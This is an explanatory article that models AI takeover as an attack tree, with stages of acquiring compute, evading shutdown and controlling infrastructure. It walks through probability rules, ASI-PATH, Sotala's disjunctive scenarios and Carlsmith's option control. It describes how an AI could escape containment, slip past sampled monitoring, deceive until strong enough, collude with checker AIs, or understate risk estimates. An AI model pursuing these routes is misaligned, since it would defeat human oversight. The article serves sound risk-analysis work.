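# AI takeover as an attack tree: required stages and alternative routes

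## What an attack tree is and why takeover is drawn as one

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains irreversible control over humanity's future. The usual worry is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. Many discussions also assume a superintelligence, an AI far better than the most capable people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or another source of power large enough to dominate everyone else.

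People who accept these definitions still disagree about how hard takeover would be. According to the weakest-link claim, which is popular with the more pessimistic writers on AI risk, human defenders have to close every gap because a superintelligence needs to find only one. Sceptics reply that takeover is a long project with many steps, and that failure at any of them would end the attempt. The AI would need hardware to run on, it would have to keep running while people tried to switch it off, and it would need the physical means to manage without them.

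Each argument sounds convincing on its own because it describes something real about attacks. Security engineers can represent both in a diagram called an attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into smaller goals. Assigning probabilities to these goals makes it possible to calculate roughly how much weight each argument deserves.

### Opening a safe

The standard example is a physical safe. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, listed four ways into one: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place so that it opens easily later. Here is a trimmed version of that tree, with invented probabilities:

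- Open the safe (OR)
  - Force the door: 0.1
  - Find the combination written down: 0.2
  - Overhear the combination (AND)
    - Listen in on the owner: 0.5
    - Get the owner to say the combination: 0.5

The tree is easiest to read from the bottom. Every line with a number is a step, a single action with some probability of success (a "leaf" in the technical literature). The two steps about the owner sit under an AND-node because the thief needs both the owner to say the combination aloud and a microphone to pick it up. Higher up, three alternative routes into the safe meet at an OR-node, where success on any one of them is enough. The line at the top is the root, the attacker's final goal.

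Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft engineers who work with a closely related diagram, gives a test for choosing between OR and AND nodes. If an event alone would cause the event above it, the engineer uses OR. If not, the engineer works out what is necessary and sufficient to cause the higher event and joins those things with AND.

An ordinary AND-node doesn't specify the order of its branches, which can be misleading. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) points out that even Schneier's original trees relied on an unstated order in places. For example, an intruder has to reach a hard drive before reading a file on it. Later researchers added a "sequential AND" for such cases.

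Once the steps have values, we can use them to calculate the values of the nodes above. Schneier began with the simplest values, marking each step possible or impossible, and then assigned costs in money. The cost of an OR-node is the cost of its cheapest branch, and the cost of an AND-node is the sum of its branches' costs. Probabilities can also be calculated up the tree, but they need more care.

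### From missiles to computer security

The attack tree developed from the fault tree, which engineers use to trace the ways a machine could fail. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell Laboratories and A. Mearns with developing fault trees for the US Air Force to evaluate the launch control system of its Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing's guide dates the invention to 1962, while *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) dates it to 1961.

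NASA adopted the method late. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back. The result was so low that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, six crews landed on the Moon and returned. That doesn't prove the calculation wrong, but it is worth remembering when an attack tree gives a very small probability of takeover.

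Security researchers borrowed the idea in the 1980s, again for missiles. Edward Amoroso, who later wrote a textbook on computer security, worked on "threat trees" for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. *We Need More Science in Cyber Security* (Hechler, 2021) reports him as saying that the National Security Agency was involved. The published record starts a little later, with the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) treats these as the first graphical technique for modelling attacks. The root of Weiss's example was gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX computer.

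Kordy and colleagues trace the name "attack trees" to a 1998 paper by Salter and others, but Schneier had already used it in a patent application filed in December 1996. Most people credit Schneier's 1999 article, which brought the method to working programmers. Much of the early work seems to have been done in classified settings, so some of the history may never become public.

### An adversary chooses

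Budde and colleagues show that basic fault trees and basic attack trees have identical structure and logic, and differ only in what they are about. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, describe that difference as one between safety, the absence of unintended failures, and security, the absence of malicious attacks. A safe's hinge rusts regardless of what else is happening, while a thief inspects the safe and chooses the easiest way in.

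Schneier's costs for the safe illustrate this. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would now have to be $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief, unlike a rusting hinge, can respond to the precaution by giving up on bribery and hiring thugs to make threats.

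Fault-tree and attack-tree analysts treat OR-nodes differently because an attacker can choose among branches, a point that Budde and colleagues think many reviews overlook. Fault-tree analysts want the total probability that at least one branch occurs. Attack-tree analysts often take only the highest probability among the branches, because an attacker may pick the most promising option and because nobody knows the probabilities of attack steps very well. Budde and colleagues calculate one small tree both ways and get 0.35 for an attack and 0.455 for a failure.

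For takeover the total is the better choice, but it assumes the attacker can try several routes, together or in turn, without one failure spoiling the others. An AI that can run as many copies at once might be able to do this. An AI that would get only one attempt before people reacted is more like the thief who picks one route. The total is never lower than the maximum, so it is the more cautious choice for a defender.

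### The two probability rules

Two events are independent if learning that one of them happened does not change the probability of the other. Two coin tosses are independent. Rain today and rain tomorrow are not, because wet days tend to come together. Where events are linked, one needs a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. The probability that both happen is always

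P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If A and B are independent, "given A" makes no difference, and the formula shrinks to P(A) × P(B). That is the rule for an AND-node. With independent branches that have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, multiply them:

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

For an OR-node it is easier to think about failure. The attacker fails only if every branch fails. Each branch fails with probability one minus its chance of success, and since the branches are independent these failure probabilities multiply. Whatever remains is the probability that at least one branch works:

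P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

In the safe example, overhearing the combination has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. All three routes fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54, so the thief gets in with probability 0.46. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 would give 0.55, which is too high because it counts cases where several routes would have worked once for each route. Using only the best route would give 0.25.

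These calculations assume that the steps are independent. Kordy and colleagues note that simple attributes such as cost can be passed up a tree directly, while probabilities need either a further assumption, such as the mutual independence of all the steps, or a different method. In the safe example, suppose the thief can listen in only when the owner is careless, and careless owners are also more likely to say the combination. If the probability that the owner says it, given that the thief is listening, is 0.8 rather than 0.5, the probability of overhearing it becomes 0.4. The probability of opening the safe then rises from 0.46 to about 0.57, even though nobody has become better at breaking locks. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise including such dependencies in the tree by defining the second event under an AND-node as "B given the occurrence of A".

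Independence also fails when one step appears in two places. Many attack trees are not strictly trees, because a single step can serve two goals higher up. Budde and colleagues give a small example in which the attacker needs x or y, and also needs y or z. If the steps are independent and each has probability 0.5, the two rules give 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The correct figure is 0.625, because success at y satisfies both requirements.

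### Cut sets and blocking sets

Much of what a tree has to teach does not depend on the numbers at all. A plan is a complete set of steps that reaches the root. If the plan has no step to spare, so that removing any one of them makes it fail, reliability engineers call it a minimal cut set. The safe has three:

- force the door
- find the combination written down
- listen in on the owner, and get the owner to say the combination

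A thief who forces the door and also finds the note reaches the root but didn't need both steps, so the pair is a cut set but not a minimal one.

The defender's counterpart is a blocking set, a set of steps whose prevention stops every plan, with no step that could be left out. Stamatelatos and colleagues call it a minimal path set because, from the engineer's side, it marks a path to the system working properly. The defender has to stop every plan, but preventing one step of a plan is enough to stop it. To protect the safe, the owner has to prevent the forced entry and prevent anyone finding the note, since each is a plan on its own. The eavesdropping plan needs two steps, so the owner can stop it either by keeping microphones out or by keeping quiet. There are therefore two blocking sets, which both include the forced entry and the note but differ in which eavesdropping step they include.

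The word "cut" is confusing because it means different things in fault trees and network security. In a fault tree, a cut set is a set of events, whether failures or an attacker's actions, that together bring the system down. In network security, a cut is usually a set of links that a defender removes to separate an intruder from a target, which is much closer to a blocking set. Someone who reads "find the smallest cut" in one literature and applies it in the other will protect the wrong thing.

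### Drawing takeover

The root of a takeover tree has to specify what counts as success. Mantel and Probst, in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, observe that analysts often leave it unclear when an attack has succeeded. They ask, among other things, whether the attacker's goal must hold only at some moment or must continue to hold. A moment may be enough for a thief at a cash machine, but it is not enough for takeover. If an AI holds a data centre for an afternoon and then loses it, it has caused an emergency, but humans are still in charge. The root is therefore an AI holding lasting control that humans cannot reverse.

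This example tree is deliberately small, and researchers have published more detailed trees of AI catastrophe. Below the root, the example has three stages, which are sub-goals that every plan in the tree must achieve. The numbers in the example are made up for illustration.

- Lasting control that humans cannot reverse (AND)
  - Acquire compute, the hardware an AI runs on (OR): three routes, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1
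  - Evade shutdown (OR): two routes, 0.3 and 0.2
  - Control infrastructure, the physical systems that would keep the AI running without human help (OR): two routes, 0.2 and 0.1

The two sides in the dispute over takeover can both be correct, because they are thinking of different parts of the tree. People who stress that an attacker needs only one gap are thinking of the OR-nodes, where each extra route helps the attacker and the defender has to watch them all. Others stress how much has to go right, which applies to the AND-node at the root, where each extra stage is another chance for the attempt to fail.

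Putting an AND at the root assumes that no single action would deliver lasting control by itself, and the tree can't be used to test that assumption. If such an action existed, by Boeing's test it would belong directly under an OR at the top, as an alternative to the three stages, and an AI that took it could skip them all.

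## Building a takeover tree and finding its numbers

The analyst builds an attack tree from the top down, first defining the root, then listing what every plan would need and the routes to each of those needs, and stopping at steps whose probability someone can estimate. The final probability depends on all of these choices, and a mistake near the top can distort it more than a poor estimate at the bottom.

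### Choosing the root

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Fault Tree Analysis* warns that a fault tree examines only one top event, so an engineer who cares about two outcomes has to draw two trees. This is easy to forget with AI, because people use "loss of control" for very different outcomes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees. The mildest, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of what US agencies count as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. Neither would count as takeover, because people could still recover.

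The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a looser definition. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), loss of control means that a model has departed so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the unwanted results. This condition could last only an afternoon. A tree with this root would have no infrastructure stage, because the AI could still rely on people to keep the power running.

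Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, instead put a major global catastrophe at the root of their tree. For the paper, they assumed that a superintelligence able to dominate everyone is not in itself a catastrophe, so half of their tree covers whether the AI would use its power harmfully. The example tree doesn't have that half because its root is lasting control, whatever the AI does with it.

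The example tree also starts from a misaligned AI that is already trying to take over, so its result is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Estimating the overall chance of takeover also requires estimating how likely it is that such an AI will exist and make the attempt.

### From stages to steps

The analyst can test whether a sub-goal is a required stage by trying to think of a plan that succeeds without it. If such a plan exists, the sub-goal belongs lower in the tree, inside a route.

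Stages also need careful names. Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, consider short text labels one of the most problematic aspects of attack trees, because they usually leave out the situation the attacker starts from. In their example, an intruder can enter a building through a window only if somebody has left it open, and a label like "enter through the window" omits that condition. They replace each label with a description of the situation before and after the step.

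"Evade shutdown" has the same weakness. It could mean surviving one company's attempt to turn the system off or surviving every later attempt by anyone. An expert would give those two readings very different probabilities. The root of the example tree is lasting control, so the stage has to mean the second.

Knowing when to stop splitting is harder. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), published by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, generally keeps dividing a step until an expert could estimate each part. It leaves out anything that would help the attacker but isn't necessary, and anything whose causes of failure it has already counted in an earlier step. It also leaves a step whole if choosing its parts would add more error than it removed, which tends to happen when there are data on how often something succeeds but not on how.

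Adding detail to the tree means asking experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer and show which step is holding the attacker back. But an expert who answers a broad question can allow for methods that nobody has listed. Experts who answer narrow questions may each picture a different method, and Murray and colleagues warn that their combined answers may then not describe a coherent scenario.

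### The example tree, calculated

The example tree stops at seven steps. If they are independent, its illustrative numbers give:

- Acquire compute: 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496
- Evade shutdown: 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44
- Control infrastructure: 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28
- Lasting control: 0.496 × 0.44 × 0.28 ≈ 0.061

The attempt succeeds about 6.1% of the time.

If someone draws the tree for IST's kind of loss of control and drops the infrastructure stage, the result rises to 0.496 × 0.44, or about 22%. If the AI could do its damage on the hardware it already had, only shutdown evasion would be left, at 44%. Two people who agree about every step in the tree could therefore quote 6% and 44% for "loss of control" because they differ on which steps it requires.

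### ASI-PATH

The fullest published model of this kind is the one by Barrett and Baum, who called it ASI-PATH, short for Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model. It follows one story, in which people build a "seed AI" that improves itself again and again until it is superintelligent and has a decisive strategic advantage. Six conditions, all joined by AND, lead to catastrophe:

- Superintelligence is possible by this means.
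- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Some of these conditions are not actions by an attacker. Whether superintelligence is possible, for instance, is a fact about the world. Barrett and Baum therefore describe ASI-PATH as a fault tree. The whole example tree would fit inside the third condition, since they define containment as anything that stops the AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

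The model branches out below the six conditions. People might create a seed AI by designing something new or by copying a human brain into software. Copying a brain works only if people can scan it, translate the scan into digital form, and run the result. Attempts to make the AI's goals safe might rely on mathematical proof before launch, on training the AI as it grows, or on some other approach. Each of these three approaches can fail in five ways, and each failure can happen before or during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 30 nodes at the bottom of this part alone.

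Many of the lists end in a catch-all, such as "other seed AI", "other novel design" or "other failure". The catch-all covers anything the list may have missed, but an expert has little basis for estimating its probability.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities for the named branches either. Each condition in ASI-PATH is treated as true or false, because they thought many of the quantities were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates were beyond the scope of the paper. They argued that the diagram still helps show which early events to watch for and where people could intervene. For example, review boards for risky research could act on the branches about creating a seed AI.

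A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added numbers to the model in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, using it to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to seize control. Goertzel thinks an AI with bad values would probably give itself away before it learned to deceive people. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values, and about whether an AI might arrive at good values by itself. Baum and colleagues used these arguments to assign probabilities to three of the model's conditions and set the other three to 1.

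| Condition | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Baum and colleagues chose these figures themselves, based on their reading of what each man had written. The two columns never differ by much more than a factor of two on any single condition, but their products differ by a factor of five, because an AND-node multiplies the probabilities and so multiplies the disagreements too.

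Baum and colleagues weighted the arguments themselves and got about 25%. They thought this was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, because they had assumed without justification that people would create a seed AI, and because a single very low value in the product would make the result very low.

### Getting the gates right

A wrong gate can matter more than a wrong number, though people usually argue over the numbers. Replacing the AND at the example tree's root with an OR would raise the result from 6.1% to about 80%.

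Sometimes the right gate isn't known. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that people might build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and "other". If any one of these is enough to keep the AI safe, the AI becomes unsafe only when all four fail, so the gate is an AND. If safety requires all four, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, so the gate is an OR. An AI that accepts correction may not need perfect goals at launch, which supports an AND gate. But safe goals may be worthless if they change as the AI improves itself, which supports an OR gate.

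Barrett and Baum labelled this gate "AND/OR?" and gave the same label to the gate that combines measures taken before launch with measures taken during self-improvement. They suggested running the model under each combination of gates, perhaps with a probability attached to each. The choice of gate can change the result greatly. If each of the four built-in measures fails independently with an invented probability of 0.5, the AND gate gives about 6% and the OR gate about 94%. An analyst who thinks the two gates equally likely would report 50%, which is about 44 percentage points off whichever gate is right.

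An analyst can also choose the wrong gate by accident. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. Their next sentence is meant to restate this, but in it the AI gains a decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If we assign each kind of failure a made-up probability of 0.5, the first sentence gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.25.

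Their definition of containment supports the "and". Baum and colleagues later wrote that containment can work either by limiting self-improvement or by restraining the superintelligence. If either is enough to contain the AI, both must fail before it escapes. Boeing's test for aircraft engineers leads to the same conclusion, because a failure to limit self-improvement would not by itself give the AI a decisive advantage. People might still contain the resulting superintelligence.

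If defenders can stop a takeover either early or late, the attacker must get past both defences to succeed, so the tree needs an AND gate. It is easy to choose OR by mistake because the description of the defence uses the word "or". Writing every node as something the attacker achieves before choosing the gate helps prevent this.

### Where step probabilities come from

Once the structure is settled, each step needs a probability. The usual sources are tests of AI systems, records of real incidents and expert judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found serious problems with all three.

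Tests, usually called evaluations, put an AI system in a controlled setting and count how often it does a particular thing. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) used contained scenarios because real loss of control cannot be safely observed. It ran each of 13 models through 20 versions of each scenario. A score based on the models' earlier behaviour correlated strongly with how often they failed (r = 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

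This is good evidence that early warning signs predict failures in the laboratory. It doesn't establish how likely an AI would be to evade shutdown outside the laboratory, where defenders respond and no one has designed the scenario. Jackson and colleagues think such tests are better at showing that a capability exists than how likely anyone is to use it successfully. Workshop participants also worried that models might recognise when they are being tested.

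Incident records come from the real world, but they rarely provide a failure rate, because a report describes one occasion on which something went wrong and seldom includes how many similar occasions passed without trouble. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incident reports alongside 102 evaluations and found the two hard to compare, because the reports describe single runs while the evaluations give rates at a fixed step limit. Workshop participants added that organisations report selectively, and that it is often unclear how much of an incident the AI caused.

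The remaining option is to ask experts, who in SaferAI's method follow a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses the differences, everyone can revise their answers, and the organisers combine the second set. For each probability, the organisers ask for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them.

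The questions link each step to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In effect, an expert considers an AI that can solve tasks only up to a certain difficulty and estimates the chance that an attacker using it would complete the step. Murray and colleagues aim to repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, so that they can read off an estimate for a new model from its test results. A computer then draws a value for every step from one expert's ranges, calculates the result, and repeats this many times across the experts to produce a spread of possible results.

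A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Some evidence suggests they do this work carefully. When the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, the reviewer objected to all three. But the test covered only one person, working in cybersecurity, where there are past attacks to compare with.

SaferAI has tried the method in depth only on cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks and asked nine experts to estimate how much AI would help in one of them. The experts agreed much better on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, no doubt partly because a probability cannot go above 1. They disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. That is discouraging for estimates of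 takeover risk, where the AI may be far more capable than any that experts have worked with.

The team also had language models play the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often lower. Models are much cheaper than people, but Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are is circular. A capable, misaligned system might have reasons to give a low number.

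Murray and colleagues believe the method would also work for loss of control, but two things that helped with cybercrime would be missing. Criminals attacked computers long before AI could help them, so an expert can start from the existing rate of attacks and adjust it, but there is no record of takeovers without AI to start from. Cybersecurity also has a standard catalogue of attackers' steps, MITRE ATT&CK, and Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control.

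Some people doubt that breaking the question up helps. A commenter on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* guessed that experts would do better if asked directly about the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) takes roughly that approach. Its survey of May and June 2026 asked forecasters directly about several kinds of harm, often under a stated scenario for AI progress.

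Direct estimates avoid the errors that come from multiplying many guesses, but they don't show the expert's reasoning. With a tree, two experts can find the step they disagree about. Collecting both kinds of estimate from the same people would be worthwhile. If an expert's step probabilities multiplied to 6% but the expert put the outcome at 30%, either some of the step estimates would be too low or the expert would have in mind a route missing from the tree.

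### How much weight the numbers can carry

Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that little empirical evidence supports anyone's probability of an AI catastrophe, and recommends that analysts also use other tools for handling uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues explain that analysts can't check a takeover model against past events the way engineers check flood models against flood records, and that takeover models are meant to help prevent the events that would supply such data. Researchers can still test some parts of a model, for instance by running a controlled trial of how much an AI helps people with a single step.

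Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their cyber models for now. Takeover estimates deserve at least as much caution. Most current models also treat their steps as independent, assume that defenders never adapt, and cover only some of the possible scenarios, so workshop participants suggested reading many of the results as lower bounds.

Errors build up quickly in the example tree. If every step is half as likely as stated, the chance of takeover falls from 6.1% to 0.9%, and if every step is twice as likely, it rises to 32%. A twofold error would not be surprising for a step that nobody has ever observed, and if the errors all ran in the same direction, the chance of takeover could be almost anywhere in that range.

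A tree may still be useful for comparing precautions or stages. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models with very different totals can rank the same precaution as most helpful, and that this agreement may matter more for decisions than the totals do. In all three versions of the example tree, controlling infrastructure is the AI's least likely stage. But the ranking stays the same only because the errors were the same at every step. If only the two infrastructure steps are twice as likely as stated, the probability of that stage rises from 0.28 to 0.52, making it the most likely stage.

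## Alternative routes: how OR-nodes help the attacker

In the example tree, the AI's best single route to acquiring compute has a probability of only 0.3, but two other routes raise the total to 0.496. The best route fails 70% of the time. The second would succeed in a fifth of those cases, raising the total to 0.44, and the third would succeed in a tenth of the remaining cases, raising it to 0.496.

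### Trying every route or picking one

If the AI has to commit to a single route, it takes the best one, and its probability of completing the stage is 0.3 instead of 0.496. With the same restriction at all three stages, the whole attempt would have a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018 probability of success, compared with 0.061 for an AI that can try every route.

The applicable figure depends mostly on whether one failed attempt closes off the remaining routes. They may stay open if the failure looks like an ordinary software fault, but they will close if every route would use up the same scarce resource.

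In one intermediate case, each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attempt. An AI that tries its routes in order, from most to least likely to succeed, then acquires compute with probability 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.384.

The AI's chance of success also depends on how much it can find out beforehand. There is a 0.496 chance that at least one route would work. If whether a route works depends on facts about the world, such as whether a particular weakness exists, an AI that could quietly discover those facts would have a 0.496 chance of succeeding in a single attempt. If it depends on luck during the attempt, investigating beforehand wouldn't help. An AI that couldn't rank the routes and chose one at random would have a 0.2 chance on average. So a defender who is sure that the AI will get only one attempt still can't assume that its chance of success is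 0.3.

### Many weak routes

The difference between trying everything and picking one grows with the number of routes. Suppose a stage has many independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success. An AI that must pick one has a 2% chance however long the list is. An AI that can try them all has an 18% chance with ten routes and passes 50% at the thirty-fifth. With a hundred routes the probability is

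1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

To keep that stage below 10%, a defender would have to cut the attacker's chance of success on each of the hundred routes to about 0.1%, a twentyfold reduction. This arithmetic is behind the fear that a clever enough attacker will always find something. It depends heavily on the routes being independent, and a long list often contains the same weakness under several names.

### Closing one route

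Closing a route makes a difference only when that route would have worked and all the others would have failed. For the best compute route, that probability is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216, so closing it lowers the stage's probability of success from 0.496 to 0.28. This reduction is smaller than the route's own 0.3 chance of success because the AI would sometimes have got its compute another way.

| Compute route closed | AI can try every route | AI must pick one |
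|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.3 |
| The 0.3 route | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| The 0.2 route | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| The 0.1 route | 0.44 | 0.3 |

If an AI must pick one route, closing any route other than the best doesn't reduce its chance of success. Closing the best route reduces that chance only by the gap between the best and second-best routes, because the AI can switch, just as Schneier's thief gives up on bribery when bribes become expensive.

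If a hundred routes each have a 2% chance of success, closing one lowers the chance that an AI able to try them all succeeds from 86.7% to 86.5%. Closing fifty lowers it to 64%, so half the closures achieve about a quarter of the possible reduction. Later closures lower the chance more. In the example tree, closing the 0.1 route lowers the chance of getting compute by 0.056 while the other two routes are open, but by 0.1 if it is the last one left. Closing the last route also stops the whole attempt, because every plan in the tree needs compute.

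### Sotala's disjunctive scenarios

The number of routes through a takeover stage is an empirical question, and Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) is one of the more careful attempts to list them. Sotala argued that there were several pathways, each sufficient by itself, so blocking one would not be enough. He was answering critics who described AI risk as a chain of events in which an AI would have to escape, then become powerful enough to take over, and do so before anyone noticed.

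One of Sotala's lists covers how an AI might become able to act on its own. It might escape, its makers might release it deliberately, or it might stay confined while people fall into the habit of doing whatever it recommends, partly because nobody gets blamed for following good advice. Perfect confinement would prevent only the first of these. Deliberate release has the most branches. A company might want to keep up with its competitors, a researcher might think confinement was wrong or believe the AI was safe, and somebody close to death might gamble on its help.

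Sotala cites automated trading as evidence that companies would take such risks. Firms trust software with enormous sums, even though a glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. This shows that firms will risk their own money for profit. It is weaker evidence that they would release a system they thought might take over the world, though many firms might not believe their system could do that.

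A second list covers how an AI might gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Sotala gives three ways for this to happen suddenly:

- Hardware gets ahead of software, so that the first program able to use it well can run as thousands or millions of AIs.
- Machines design faster machines, which design faster ones still.
- An AI designs a smarter AI, which does the same in turn.

In the fourth way, people gradually hand jobs over to AI systems until those systems run large parts of society. Sotala stresses that these routes can reinforce one another. That makes them more dangerous in combination, but it also means the OR formula, which assumes independence, doesn't strictly apply.

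Both lists contain routes to a stage. Acting freely is not enough for takeover if the AI is weak, and a powerful AI may still be confined. The later book chapter, Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, combines these lists with other kinds of alternatives. A summary from 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, sets them out in a table and builds four whole scenarios by taking an entry from each part:

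- **The classic takeover.** A single AI improves itself, escapes, gathers resources in secret and strikes.
- **The gradual takeover.** Companies and governments hand functions to many AIs until they depend on them.
- **The wars of the desperate AIs.** Several fairly weak AIs attack early, each afraid that another will get ahead of it.
- **Is humanity feeling lucky?** Google follows the advice of its strategy AI until it is the dominant world power.

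In an attack tree, whole scenarios like these would sit under an OR at the very top, each with an AND inside it. The critics' chain of events still applies to the classic takeover, which needs the AI to improve itself, escape and win. But by Sotala's argument, breaking that one chain doesn't show that people are safe.

A long list of scenarios can make the defender's task look bigger than it is. The table has nine specific sources of capability and nine specific ways to gain autonomy, which makes 81 pairs, but a defender who could close all nine ways to gain autonomy would stop all 81.

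Sotala also doesn't assign probabilities to the entries. If nine independent routes each had a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the stage would have about a 0.9% chance, and if each had a 10% chance, it would have about a 61% chance. A list of alternatives establishes only that the stage is at least as likely as its most likely route. That is enough to answer someone who dismisses the whole risk because they reject one premise, but it doesn't show that the risk is large.

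Some alternatives change the root of the tree instead of adding routes to it. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means at least ten million deaths. Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish translation of the chapter, gives the example of an AI that destroys much of humanity and is itself destroyed. This AI never dominates the world, so it never has a decisive advantage, but the outcome is still a catastrophe. Some defences might prevent domination without preventing a catastrophe.

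Such an event would not count as success in the example tree, because the root is lasting control. But a catastrophe could make a later takeover easier by weakening institutions and making it harder for people to coordinate. Sotala considers this a reason to worry about the lesser advantage too.

### Option control

If blocking one route isn't enough, a defender might try to leave the AI with no worthwhile plan. In *How might we solve the alignment problem* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates "motivation control", which shapes what an AI wants, from "option control", which shapes what it can do. An AI's options depend on its capabilities and its surroundings, so option control includes withholding a dangerous skill and securing a data centre. Complete option control would keep people safe however bad the AI's motives were.

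Carlsmith calls an option dangerous if it has a non-trivial chance of success. Perfect option control means that no such option exists, or in symbols,

max P(takeover given the option) < ε,

where the maximum covers every option the AI has and ε is the largest chance that people are willing to call trivial. This is a condition on the AI's best available plan. If that plan is too good, closing all the worse ones does not help to meet the condition.

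An "option" here has to include combinations of routes. Trying a hundred routes is one option, and it has an 87% chance of success even if each route has only a 2% chance. In the example tree, with ε set at 2%, an AI that must pick one route at each stage would satisfy the condition because its best plan has a 1.8% chance of success. An AI that can try every route would have a 6.1% chance, which violates the condition.

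The defender can meet the condition without closing every route in the tree. Cutting only the two infrastructure routes to a tenth of their stated values would lower the chance of takeover to about 0.65%, even for an AI that could try everything.

Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, doubts that people could meet this condition against a superintelligence, and quotes Nick Bostrom's prediction about a confined one: "sooner or later, it will out." The main difficulty is that it might use strategies that people could not anticipate and block, or recognise in time to interrupt.

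Even ordinary strategies can be too numerous for a defender to block. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The second robber could have come up with any of the first one's plans, but there are far too many to block them all. Because the two are equally skilled, the thief's advantage comes only from the OR-node, which lets the theft succeed if any one plan works.

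Watching the AI would help, because recognising an attack is easier than predicting it. But checking takes a lot of work. In Carlsmith's example, an AI needs five uncaught actions to escape and people check one action in a thousand, so all five go unchecked 99.5% of the time. If the escape took a thousand actions, all of them would go unchecked only about 37% of the time. Even if a check caught the AI, it might finish escaping before anyone responded.

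Other AIs could do the checking faster and more cheaply, and Carlsmith thinks defenders would need some kind of superhuman help. But a helper clever enough to recognise a superintelligence's plans might cooperate with it instead of reporting it. Testing the defences also has limits, because the AI may think of a way through that a team of test attackers missed.

These are reasons for doubt, not proof of impossibility. Carlsmith also points out that somewhat weaker AIs would already exist when the first superintelligence arrived, and people could have used them to strengthen defences. He still considers it "disturbingly plausible" that very rapid progress would give the first superintelligence a decisive advantage.

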